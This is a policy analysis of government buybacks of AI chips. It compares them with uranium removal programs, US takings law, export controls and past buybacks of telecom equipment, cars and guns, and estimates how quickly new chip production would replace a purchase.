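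Compensating a customer can make a sale unprofitable even when the government's offer covers the owner's debt. Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 H100s and owes $22 million on them, and the government offers $30 million. A customer has reserved all the chips for another two years at $2.00 an hour each, but the market rent has since risen to $2.70. At 8,000 hours a year, renting replacements would cost the customer an extra $11.2 million over the two years. If the contract lets the customer recover that sum, the owner would have to pay out $33.2 million, which is $3.2 million more than the government offered.

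Here, the customer holds much of the chips' value because it signed its contract before rents rose. An offer that looks generous to the owner could still fail unless the government paid the customer or found it other chips. Many contracts cap damages, so the customer's claim might be smaller, but the government would have to read the contract before making an offer.

### What the US government could take

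The US government could take chips on its own territory from unwilling owners, as Australia did with certain guns, but Congress would first have to pass a law authorizing it. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Even with such a law, the Takings Clause of the US Constitution would require the government to pay owners "just compensation".

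The Takings Clause protects movable goods as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a program that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government to sell or give away. The Court ruled that this was a taking and that the government had to pay, even though the growers kept a claim to any net profit from the sales.

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts leave out any increase caused by the government's own demand, as the Supreme Court did in *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat the government requisitioned during the Second World War. The government's demand would raise the price it paid in a voluntary chip buyback, but in a compulsory one it could argue for the price before the program began.

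When the government takes property, the owner usually can't recover lost business profits. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the army had taken a Maryland family's land for a weapons testing ground. The family lost a corn-canning business that it could not re-establish elsewhere, but the Court let it recover only for the land. A chip's market value already includes the rent it can earn, because a buyer would pay for that income. But an AI developer would get nothing extra for the revenue it expected from a model it could no longer train. Compulsory purchase therefore costs the government much less than persuading a leading developer to sell, and the developer bears the difference.

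Temporary takings are an exception. The army took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War and later returned it. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for the customers it had lost in the meantime. A government that took chips for two years and gave them back might face similar claims.

The law also treats lenders and customers differently. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Court said suppliers with liens on unfinished boats deserved compensation after the government took title to the boats and made the liens unenforceable. But in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company with a contract to buy steel below the market price got nothing when the government requisitioned the mill's output, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. The cloud customer in the example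 above could lose its $11.2 million advantage in much the same way.

### Restrictions without a purchase

Monitored hosting leaves the owner with title, so the government might owe nothing. When a rule restricts property without taking it, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Owners often lose even when the damage is severe. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking without compensation, although the owner said it cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

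A ban on large training runs would probably reduce the value of most chips much less than that. If hosting rules cut a chip's value by a fifth, the owner's takings claim under *Penn Central* would be weak. The government might still pay owners to cooperate quickly.

Owners could be owed compensation if officials took physical control of their chips. Under *Horne*, a program that takes possession of goods is a taking that requires compensation, even if the owner keeps some financial interest in them. Requiring chips to be kept in a government building, where officials decided who could use them, would look more like the raisin program in *Horne* than like a limit on training. An owner who can choose a private site and keep running permitted work has a weaker claim to compensation.

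Inspections raise a similar question. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court ruled that California had to compensate farms if it gave union organizers a right to enter their land. The Court allowed reasonable inspections as a condition of a permit, and a permit condition may be the safer way to write a rule for chip clusters.

In the 1970s a company part-owned by General Atomics' predecessor built a plant in South Carolina to extract plutonium and uranium from spent nuclear fuel. President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977, and the plant never went into commercial operation. The owners sued for compensation and lost their appeal in 1988, in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*. The case gives limited support to a government that wants to restrict a dangerous activity without paying, because the plant's owners had always known they needed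 a federal license to run it, while people who bought H100s for use in the United States had no warning that they might need one.

### Chips in other countries

American officials can't enter a data center in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi and take the chips without the local government's consent. Even if a US law applied there on paper, American marshals couldn't enforce it. The owner's nationality matters less than the chips' location. The US government can take a foreign company's chips in Texas if it pays for them. It could also order an American company to give up chips it holds in Singapore and penalize the company if it refused, but Singapore could stop the chips from leaving.

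Some foreign owners are close to their governments. The national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which is building data centers there. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized each company to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. An offer to buy those chips back would be a diplomatic matter from the start, and either government could ask for something other than money, as Belarus did.

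In China, even private companies need the state's cooperation. The United States approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several big internet companies then obtained about 10,000 chips each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Those 600,000 are about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, counting each H200 as one H100 because the two have the same peak speed.

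Beijing has reportedly also made some approvals conditional on companies buying Chinese chips, as Tang and Tran describe in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A government that controls purchases this closely is unlikely to let its companies sell a large stock of chips to Washington without a say in the terms.

### What a chip supplier can demand after delivery

Conditions on chip exports are the closest equivalent to supplier consent rights over uranium. Since 15 January 2026 American officials have considered sales of H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches several conditions:

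- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can be no more than half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own users and keep unauthorized people from reaching the chips remotely.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

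The Bureau still presumes it will deny licenses to re-export the chips to China or transfer them within the country. A Chinese company that wanted to sell its H200s to another Chinese company would therefore need an American license and should expect a refusal. This requirement resembles the American right to approve transfers of nuclear material. But none of these conditions gives Washington an option to buy the chips or demand them back.

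They are also hard to enforce. Tang and Tran point out that companies can redirect chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company, and that American leverage inside China is limited. H200s in China are not covered by anything like an IAEA safeguards agreement.

The trade has stopped for now, although the Commerce Department did not withdraw the rule. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

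A rule that took effect two days later puts more limits on what owners can do with chips they already have. It requires a license when a data center anywhere in the world gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

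An installed chip can come under the rule if its use changes, as the National Law Review explains in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Suppliers who sell chips without a license must warn the recipients about the restriction, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The law firm Katten warns in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule may also affect companies that finance foreign data centers. A lender could then have a reason to press an owner to comply.

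Congress may add a way to check where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The act was still not law in early December, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century, so the act's chances look good.

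The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The committee's version allowed up to a year to impose the requirement and gave officials a choice of methods, including location software and periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move chips before an audit they know is coming. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The bill text quoted in the paper applies to exported or transferred chips, so it would probably miss a chip that is already abroad and stays where it is.

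Nvidia may act sooner. It said at the end of November that specialist AI clouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia can insist on this because those companies want its next generation of chips, whereas an institute with a closed reactor doesn't need more fuel from its supplier.

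That leverage lasts only while buyers have no good alternative. Germany's FRM II reactor got its HEU from Russia when the United States would not supply it. China is trying to replace Nvidia's chips with its own, and Tang and Tran warn that each new monitoring condition may give Chinese companies another reason to switch.

### Are companies harder to deal with than states?

Agreement is probably easier to get for chips inside the United States. A company can sell equipment without a summit or a change in foreign policy. Its lenders want repayment and its customers want computing power or damages, and a government can put a price on all of these. If the company still refuses, Congress can authorize a compulsory purchase. Washington had no such power over Belarus, where nearly 100 kg of highly enriched uranium has stayed since 2011 even though the United States had offered to help pay for its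 removal.

Private claims on the accelerators make a buyback slower and more expensive than you would expect from the number of owners. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, but a deal with one of them could involve many leases and customer contracts, and smaller clouds often have lenders as well. A state can sometimes clear such claims by ordering its own institute to comply, but a company generally has to buy out each one or wait for the contract to end.

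Abroad, a chip program could face both kinds of obstacle at once. A private cloud company in the Gulf might be willing to sell and have its lenders' consent, but still need an export permit from a government that wants something else from Washington.

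## Does stock that has been removed stay removed?

A removal does little good if the material can return to dangerous use, or if its former owner can order more. HEU removals have prevented both fairly well, because plants can dilute the uranium and the United States now exports very little HEU. A government could disable a chip just as reliably by shredding it. But if it bought a tenth of the world's stock, chip makers would replace those chips in about five weeks at recent growth rates.

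### What happens to HEU after delivery

In 2016, Japan and the United States committed to reducing the HEU at many Japanese facilities. Japan sent about 45 kg to the United States over three years, according to WBIR, a Tennessee television station. That is at most 1.8 significant quantities. More than 30 kg came from three sites in 2022, according to Nuclear News. Plants such as Y-12, a federal uranium complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, then downblended the material into LEU, the kind power stations use.

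Spent fuel needs an extra step because it also contains fission products. At H Canyon, where the Venezuelan fuel is due to go, workers dissolve fuel in acid and separate out the uranium chemically. This doesn't change the enrichment, so HEU comes out as HEU. Until someone dilutes it, its security depends on guards, although a federal nuclear complex presumably guards it better than a closed institute would. Returned HEU was not always diluted. In the late 1960s the US government reportedly wanted it for its own weapons.

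Suppose the 45 kg from Japan was 90% enriched, and a plant mixed it with natural uranium to make fuel at 4.5%, a typical level for power stations. The plant would need about 1,015 kg of natural uranium and would produce 1,060 kg of LEU, roughly a twentieth of what a large power reactor loads in a year. All the original uranium-235 would remain, spread through more than 20 times as much uranium.

Chemical processing can't undo the mixing because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are almost identical chemically. An enrichment plant has to separate them using the roughly 1% difference in their mass, and repeat the process many times. Recovering one significant quantity at 90% enrichment from this LEU would take about 1,300 separative work units. An early, simple type of centrifuge does roughly one unit a year, so 1,300 of them would need about a year.

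A state with an enrichment plant can make bomb material from low-enriched uranium (LEU) with about a quarter of the work it would need starting from natural uranium. A thief without an enrichment plant can't make a bomb from LEU.

### Four things to do with a purchased chip

A government that has paid for a chip can destroy it, lock it up, put it to work under inspection or sell it on.

| Route | What it preserves | What could return to use |
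|---|---|---|
| Certified destruction | Scrap | Nothing, if inspectors check what goes into the shredder |
| Guarded storage | Working chips that earn nothing | All the chips, once someone installs them again |
| Monitored hosting | Permitted work and the income from it | All the chips, if the owner evades or expels the inspectors |
| Resale | Permitted or unrestricted work, and some of the government's money | All the chips, unless the new owner accepts monitoring |

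Destroying chips is the closest equivalent to downblending. In one way it is more final, since no plant can turn shredded silicon back into a processor, but it leaves nothing as useful as reactor fuel. An owner could also cheat by reporting a working chip as broken, or claiming to have shredded it, and then running it somewhere else.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to prevent this by counting broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until its technical body has arranged to certify their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and they may not salvage or resell parts unless the technical body expressly allows it. The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex that nobody has written yet.

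The rule on parts makes sense because some parts are scarce. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes high-bandwidth memory as the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Salvaging the memory would be difficult because it sits in the same package as the processor, but a failed chip might also be repairable.

The draft relies on records to track chips that stay intact. Each country would submit a register of the chips in its covered clusters, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A chip could then leave the register only through a recorded transfer or a destruction certificate.

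Storage and hosting are both reversible. A large data center that becomes a monitored facility keeps its chips in the same racks, with the same power and cooling. If the host government expelled the inspectors, a banned training run could start almost at once. Stored chips would take longer to put back into use, because someone would have to install them in a working cluster again.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that if countries scrapped their chips and dismantled the supply chain, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would still let countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI models, and they rely on inspections and enforcement to stop a violator in time. Gathering the chips in a limited number of known sites would also make it easier for other countries to disable them.

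The government would recover some of the purchase price by reselling the chips, as USEC did with Russian uranium. But a resold chip, unlike downblended uranium, is as capable as it was before the buyback. If the new owner accepts no monitoring, the government will have paid only to change who owns the chip.

### How the supply of new HEU dried up

In the 1960s, an institute that gave up its HEU could probably have ordered more. The United States was the largest supplier, and many reactors ran on HEU even though LEU would have been enough. In 1964 the US government reportedly began selling HEU abroad without requiring customers to return the spent fuel. Over four decades it exported about 25.6 metric tons, almost all to Canada, Japan and western Europe.

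| Period | US exports of HEU |
|---|---|
| 1967, the peak year | More than 2,500 kg |
| By the early 1970s | About 1,200 kg a year |
| 1978 | Nearly 700 kg |
| 1990 | About 160 kg |
| 1995 and 1996 | None |

Several policies reduced HEU exports. After India's 1974 test, the Carter administration decided to avoid new export commitments unless a project had exceptional merit and could not use fuel of lower enrichment. Any supply of more than 15 kg needed the president's direct approval. The conversion program that began in 1978 reduced demand, because reactors running on LEU do not need new HEU. A 1992 law then limited exports to operators willing to convert, and only while the United States was actively developing an LEU fuel for their reactors.

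Supporters of conversion also opposed building new reactors that ran on HEU, because an operator that accepted a loss of performance by converting might then have to compete with a new HEU reactor elsewhere. FRM II started up in 2004 despite this opposition, using Russian HEU, and in 2005 Congress loosened the export rules for isotope producers in Canada and Europe. Even so, American HEU exports stayed far below their old level.

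The removal programs could not have kept up with the old rate of supply. NNSA's total for the nearly 30 years since 1996 is 7,350 kg, about what the United States alone would have exported in six years at the early-1970s rate. The comparison is rough because NNSA's figure includes plutonium and Soviet-supplied material.

### How fast the stock of chips is growing

The computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips add up to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents sold in the third quarter of 2025, up from 1.4 million in the same quarter a year earlier.

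Epoch AI reports that the computing power chip makers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It sees some sign of a further slowdown, but this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips arrives in volume.

These are growth rates for new supply, but the effect of buying part of the stock depends on how fast the stock itself grows. The best recent candidate for that rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that figure describes sales, it is still a reasonable guide, because a stock fed by steadily growing sales eventually grows at about the same rate as the sales. At that rate, the stock would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 52 million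 by the end of 2026.

### How long until new chips replace a purchase

Let S be the stock when the government makes its purchase, and suppose the stock would grow by a factor g each year without the program. In t years, chip makers add S(gᵗ − 1). A program that buys a fraction f of the stock removes fS. The two are equal when

t = ln(1 + f) / ln(g)

If the program buys 5% and the stock doubles every year, t is 0.07 years, or 26 days. With the newer growth factor of 2.6, t is 19 days. The table also includes the threefold growth of 2025 and a slower rate of 20% a year.

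| Growth of the stock per year | 5% purchase | 10% purchase | 50% purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 98 days | 191 days | 2.2 years |
| 2-fold | 26 days | 50 days | 7 months |
| 2.6-fold | 19 days | 36 days | 5 months |
| 3-fold | 16 days | 32 days | 4 months |

Spending $50 billion to $80 billion on 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the 2025 stock, would therefore set the world's total back by 36 days. If the government bought the same number a year later, from a stock of 52 million, new production would replace them in two weeks.

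The formula ignores chips that wear out, but Epoch AI expects this to have only a small effect on the total while sales grow this fast. It also assumes that the purchase doesn't affect production, which is probably close to true in the short run. Factories can't expand quickly, because TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and only three companies supply most of the memory. Over several years, sellers with money to spend could encourage manufacturers to build more capacity, which would shorten the replacement time. A buyback could also reduce orders if customers took it as a sign of stricter rules to come.

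New chips can replace the computing power that a buyback removes, but they won't all be in the same places. Many would go to leading developers, the owners least likely to have sold any. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total in 2025. After 36 days, the world could have as much computing power as before the buyback, with more of it in clusters suited to large training runs.

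### What sellers could do with the money

Holders of highly enriched uranium often received low-enriched fuel in exchange, which did not help them replace the material they gave up. A company paid in cash for its chips can use the money to buy more. It would probably buy a newer model, since Nvidia's combined sales of the H100 and the similar H200 fell from about 790,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later.

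Suppose a company sells 1,000 H100s to the government for $30,000 each. In Epoch AI's sales data, the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, has an average price of $43,000 and about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. The $30 million would buy 697 B300s, which have the computing power of about 1,760 H100s. The company would then have about three quarters more computing power than it sold.

Electricity might limit the upgrade. Each B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100, so the power that ran 1,000 H100s could run only about 500 B300s. Those chips would provide about 1,260 H100-equivalents and cost $21.5 million, leaving $8.5 million of the payment to put towards servers and networking. If the price of a B300 rose above about $76,000, the payment would buy less computing power than the company had sold.

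Economists have studied how sellers buy replacements in car scrappage programs. With chips, if the factories have already sold everything they can make, a seller that buys 500 B300s takes them from another customer, so the immediate effect on the world total may be small. But the government's payment would have helped the seller outbid that customer, which would be dangerous if the seller were more likely to use the chips for a large training run.

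### Limits on production and purchases

Capping production is the most direct way to make a purchase last, but freezing output would not be enough. If chip makers had held output at the rate of the third quarter of 2025, they would still have replaced 2 million H100-equivalents in about seven weeks. Limiting growth in the total stock to 20% a year would lengthen that to about six months. With a stock of 20 million, the industry could then add only 4 million in a year, so it would have to cut production by roughly three quarters.

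The purchase would reduce the stock for good only if chip makers did no more than replace chips that wore out. HEU exports came close to a comparable halt. A cap on chip production would require policing few factories, but it would make existing chips scarcer and raise the price their owners would accept. A government that wanted both a cap and a buyback would do better to agree on buyback prices before announcing the cap.

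A purchase limit would bar sellers from buying new chips for, say, three years. It would have to cover rentals too, because a company can sell its own servers and then rent computing power from a cloud provider. Even a limit with no loopholes would leave other customers free to buy the chips, so a limit makes most sense when the government is worried about a particular developer.

The registration scheme drafted by Scher and colleagues would let the total number of AI chips keep growing but stop new ones from disappearing. Inspectors would follow the chips and their memory from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation in a declared cluster. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

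### Why removing untracked chips could still help

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s can do the same training run whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million. This answers a possible objection, similar to the refill calculation, that new chips will soon far outnumber the existing stock and make tracking down old ones hardly worth the trouble.

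By this reasoning, a buyback should target untracked chips. Suppose 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents are untracked, and a program buys half of them. At 2.6-fold growth, new production replaces those 500,000 in nine days. But if every new chip is registered and stays tracked, the untracked stock remains at 500,000 while the tracked stock grows.

The benefit depends on how well registration works. If 1% of new production went unregistered, the untracked stock would return to 1 million after about 16 months. At 0.1%, this would take more than three years, and at 3%, less than eight months. The 3% rate is plausible, since Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling to China equals about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

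Willing sellers would be hard to find. Someone hiding chips for a forbidden project has no reason to come forward, and a smuggler's customer may fear prosecution. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary programs can give governments enough assurance, partly because the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back. Payment might still attract dealers and small companies that care only about the price, and each working chip they sold would be one fewer for a hidden cluster.

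## Are buybacks of privately owned goods a better model?

Nuclear removal teams mostly dealt with states and their institutes, but governments have also paid companies and households to give up goods they were using. Three such programs resemble a chip buyback. One pays American telecom carriers to replace Chinese equipment. Another paid American drivers to scrap old cars in 2009, and the third bought newly banned guns from Australians in 1996 and 1997. These programs are better models than uranium removal for paying private owners. But each operated inside one country, and most of the goods could each do harm on their own.

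### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

In March 2020 Congress enacted the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, out of concern that China could use equipment made by Huawei and ZTE to spy on American networks. The law directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. The industry calls this "rip and replace". Carriers that receive certain federal subsidies must remove the equipment, as must any others that accept the reimbursement.

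Carriers with ten million or fewer customers could apply, but only for equipment they had obtained by 30 June 2020, according to the FCC. The cutoff prevents carriers from buying cheap Chinese equipment just to have the government pay to replace it. A chip program would need a similar cutoff, or dealers could import old chips to sell to the government.

Carriers send claims to the FCC, which repays costs they have "reasonably incurred" rather than offering a price for the old equipment. Its reviewers ask whether a carrier replacing its equipment would normally face the cost, how it compares with the cost of alternatives, and whether the new equipment does more than the old. They also compare each claim with a catalog of expected prices. By late May 2026 they had received 57,743 claims, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report*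 (2026).

This works because a carrier can buy equipment from another manufacturer that does the same job without the same security concern. The replacement serves much the same purpose as LEU fuel in a reactor. An AI chip's computing power makes it both useful and dangerous, so a government that replaced an H100 with an equally capable chip would gain nothing unless the new one had better monitoring. The payment rule would suit monitored hosting better, since moving servers to another building also means paying for transport, cabling and installation.

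#### A budget set too early

Congress appropriated $1.9 billion for the program in December 2020, ten months before carriers could apply. The FCC later approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, which left the program $3.08 billion short. Carriers received reduced payments and repeatedly missed their deadlines. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing amount from the Treasury, which it did three months later.

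The FCC has since repaid the loan from a spectrum auction with $3.572 billion in winning bids, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace* (2026). The program still cost the government money, because it could have spent the auction proceeds on something else.

A government that set a budget for a chip buyback before it had a register of chips could make the same mistake. It would also have less time to correct it, because chip prices can change a good deal in a few months, and the carriers waited more than two years for Congress to fill the gap. Buying a tenth of the world's AI chips would cost $50 billion to $80 billion, which is 10 to 16 times as much as the whole telecom program.

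#### Slow even with full funding

Most carriers received their first payment from the new money on 8 May 2025 and had a year to finish. By mid-June 2026, more than six years after the law passed, carriers had certified the work complete for 53 (42%) of the 126 applications in the main group, made up of carriers with two million or fewer customers. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, 30% of the approved costs. Level 3 Communications, which was outside the main group, got only about 30% of its approved costs and has until May 2027 to finish.

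The number of applications is a poor measure of how much equipment carriers have removed, because one application may cover anything from a few towers to a network across several states. Carriers must list what they removed and what they bought to replace it in spending reports twice a year, but in its report to Congress the FCC doesn't give a total for the equipment or estimate how much spying the program has prevented. It measures how fast it handles claims and how many payments were improper (fewer than one in a thousand).

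On 1 May 2026 the FCC gave 26 companies more time and said it did not expect further extensions to be needed. It granted four more in September. *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports another 14 in October.

Half of the 26 companies blamed supply chains, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). Seven had trouble with permits. One operator found a migratory bird's nest on a pole, and another had to send materials by barge and then helicopter to roadless sites in Alaska.

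A chip program would avoid most of these local problems, because large data centers have roads and staff. Two of the delays in the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement* (2026) are more relevant. Country Wireless, in Wisconsin, could not finish five sites because the tower owner allows only crews it has certified, and the scheduled crew had withdrawn. A chip owner who rents space in someone else's data center could have the same problem. NfinityLink, another small carrier, faced a wait of up to 12 months for network equipment because data center construction was using up supply. If chip owners also had to move into new monitored sites, they would compete for much of the same equipment.

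#### Equipment that went missing

Texas 10, a small broadband company, removed the covered equipment from its network and certified that it had disposed of everything, but it had lost some of the equipment and couldn't confirm what had happened to it. In the FCC's *In the Matter of Texas 10, LLC* (2026), the company agreed to pay $10,000. It had not claimed any money for the missing items, and it cooperated once the FCC asked. Utah Broadband paid $11,000 after it admitted that it couldn't confirm it had properly destroyed foreign equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

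These companies had signed up for the program and knew that inspectors might come, but some of their equipment still disappeared after it was removed from the network and before it was shredded. The penalties would also be much too small for chips. A new H100 costs at least $25,000, so an owner who could sell a single "lost" one would make more than the fine. A program that pays for certified destruction would need to base penalties on the value of any missing chips and, ideally, have someone watch the chips being shredded.

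The telecom program has one advantage that a chip buyback would lack. Since 2022 companies have been unable to import and sell new Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment in the United States, and the FCC widened the ban in June 2026 (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026)). A carrier that has removed its Huawei equipment therefore can't easily go back to it.

### Scrapping cars in 2009

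In June 2009, during a recession, President Obama signed the Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Act, which created the Car Allowance Rebate System, commonly called "Cash for Clunkers". The program was meant to bring forward car sales, with some fuel savings as a secondary benefit.

A driver could trade in an old vehicle and get $3,500 or $4,500 off a new one, and the government repaid the dealer. The old vehicle had to be drivable and less than 25 years old, and in most cases it had to get no more than 18 miles per gallon. The owner also had to have registered and insured it for the previous year, which stopped people from buying wrecks to trade in. For a new passenger car, the discount was $3,500 if the car got at least four miles per gallon more than the old vehicle, and $4,500 if it got at least ten more.

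The dealer then had to destroy the old engine. Mechanics drained the oil, poured in a solution of sodium silicate and ran the engine until it seized. A scrapyard could sell many of the other parts but had to crush or shred the rest of the vehicle. This rule gave the government a cheap and nearly irreversible way to disable a machine. It also kept dealers from exporting the old cars. Without a similar rule, chip owners could export the servers they had replaced.

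The program ran from 24 July to 24 August. Its first $1 billion lasted about a week, and Congress added $2 billion. It subsidized 677,842 purchases at a cost of $2.85 billion, with an average voucher of $4,209, according to *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (Mian and Sufi, 2010). Each purchase took one old vehicle off the road, so the program removed about 0.3% of the roughly 250 million vehicles in the country.

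#### Sales that would have happened anyway

Car sales jumped during the program and fell afterwards, but they had been volatile for months, and manufacturers were running promotions of their own. Mian and Sufi therefore compared 957 American cities, which together had 92% of the population. For each city, they divided the number of vehicles in 2008 that would later qualify for the program by the number of new cars people normally bought there in a month. Cities with a high ratio had more to gain from the vouchers. If the program raised sales, sales should have jumped more in these cities than in cities with a low ratio.

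Cities with more qualifying vehicles did buy more cars, and the jump came exactly in July and August. Mian and Sufi estimate that the program produced about 360,000 extra sales, assuming that cities with very few qualifying vehicles were unaffected. The other 318,000 or so buyers would have bought a car in those two months even without the voucher. The government spent about $7,900 per extra sale.

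Almost all of the extra sales were purchases that people would otherwise have made within months. Over the following months, people in the more exposed cities bought fewer cars than people elsewhere, and by the end of March 2010 the gain had almost entirely disappeared. Government economists had expected the reversal to take three to five years. Mian and Sufi also repeated their test for other months between 2004 and 2008, and none showed a jump or a reversal as large. The method can't detect an effect that raised sales equally everywhere, but such an effect would have to be consistent with the sharp drop in the exposed cities. In the version of their paper published in 2012, Mian and Sufi estimated 370,000 extra sales and found that later declines offset most of them within ten months.

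Later studies reached similar results with different methods. In *Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"* (2013), Shanjun Li, Joshua Linn and Elisheba Spiller used Canada as the comparison because it had no program on this scale. They also found about 370,000 extra sales in the two months and could not rule out that the gain beyond 2009 was zero. In *Cash for Corollas* (2017), Mark Hoekstra, Steven Puller and Jeremy West compared Texas households with vehicles just below and just above the fuel economy cutoff. The extra sales disappeared within seven to nine months. The program even reduced spending on new vehicles, because its rules steered buyers towards smaller and cheaper cars.

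#### What this means for chips

These studies measure new sales, which a chip buyback would not aim to raise. The scrapped engines never ran again, but how much use the program prevented depends on how long the old cars would otherwise have stayed on the road. The voucher replaced the ordinary trade-in value, so an owner with a car worth $6,000 had no reason to hand it over for $4,500. The program therefore drew in low-value vehicles, many of which probably had only a few years left. A fixed price for chips would likewise attract those near retirement, and buying a chip six months before its owner would have shredded it prevents only six months of use.

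The replacement rule is a worse fit. A driver had to buy a new car to get any money, so the number of cars on the road did not fall. The new cars burned less fuel per mile, which was the program's goal. More efficient replacement chips, however, would add to the danger.

Finally, Mian and Sufi could count the qualifying vehicles because American cars are registered, and a data company had compiled the registrations for every county. Without a similar register of small chip clusters, a government would struggle to tell whether a buyback had worked.

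### Australia's gun buyback

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. Twelve days later, police ministers from the federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles and semi-automatic or pump-action shotguns, with narrow exemptions for people such as farmers and professional shooters. The states and territories, which control gun law in Australia, then passed the bans. They also required all gun owners to have a license, show a good reason for owning a gun, and register every gun.

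Anyone holding a newly banned gun had to surrender it, but the government paid for it. Australia's constitution requires the federal government to acquire property on "just terms", somewhat like the American rule on just compensation. Officials used a national price list based on market values and valued unlisted guns individually. The price had to reflect the market before the ban, since afterwards hardly anyone could legally buy the guns. The federal government funded the program by raising its health levy from 1.5% to 1.7% of taxable income for one year, which brought in about A$500 million.

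Australia's gun buyback ran for about a year from late 1996. Owners handed in roughly 650,000 guns and received a little over A$300 million in compensation, or just under A$500 per gun. Administration cost tens of millions more. The government had raised enough money at the start, which Congress did not do for the telecom program.

A price list would suit chips fairly well, because two H100s differ less than two old shotguns do. Gun and chip buybacks differ more in what owners lose. An AI developer loses revenue and research, while a shooter loses a hobby gun, or perhaps a farm tool, and can often buy a permitted gun instead.

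#### An incomplete count

Several states had not required owners to register rifles and shotguns before 1996, so nobody knew how many banned guns there were. The government had an exact count of the guns it destroyed, but only a rough idea of how many it missed. Estimates of the share of all private guns that the buyback removed range from about a fifth to a third. Since the buyback collected 650,000 guns, these estimates imply that the original total was anywhere from about 2 million to more than 3 million.

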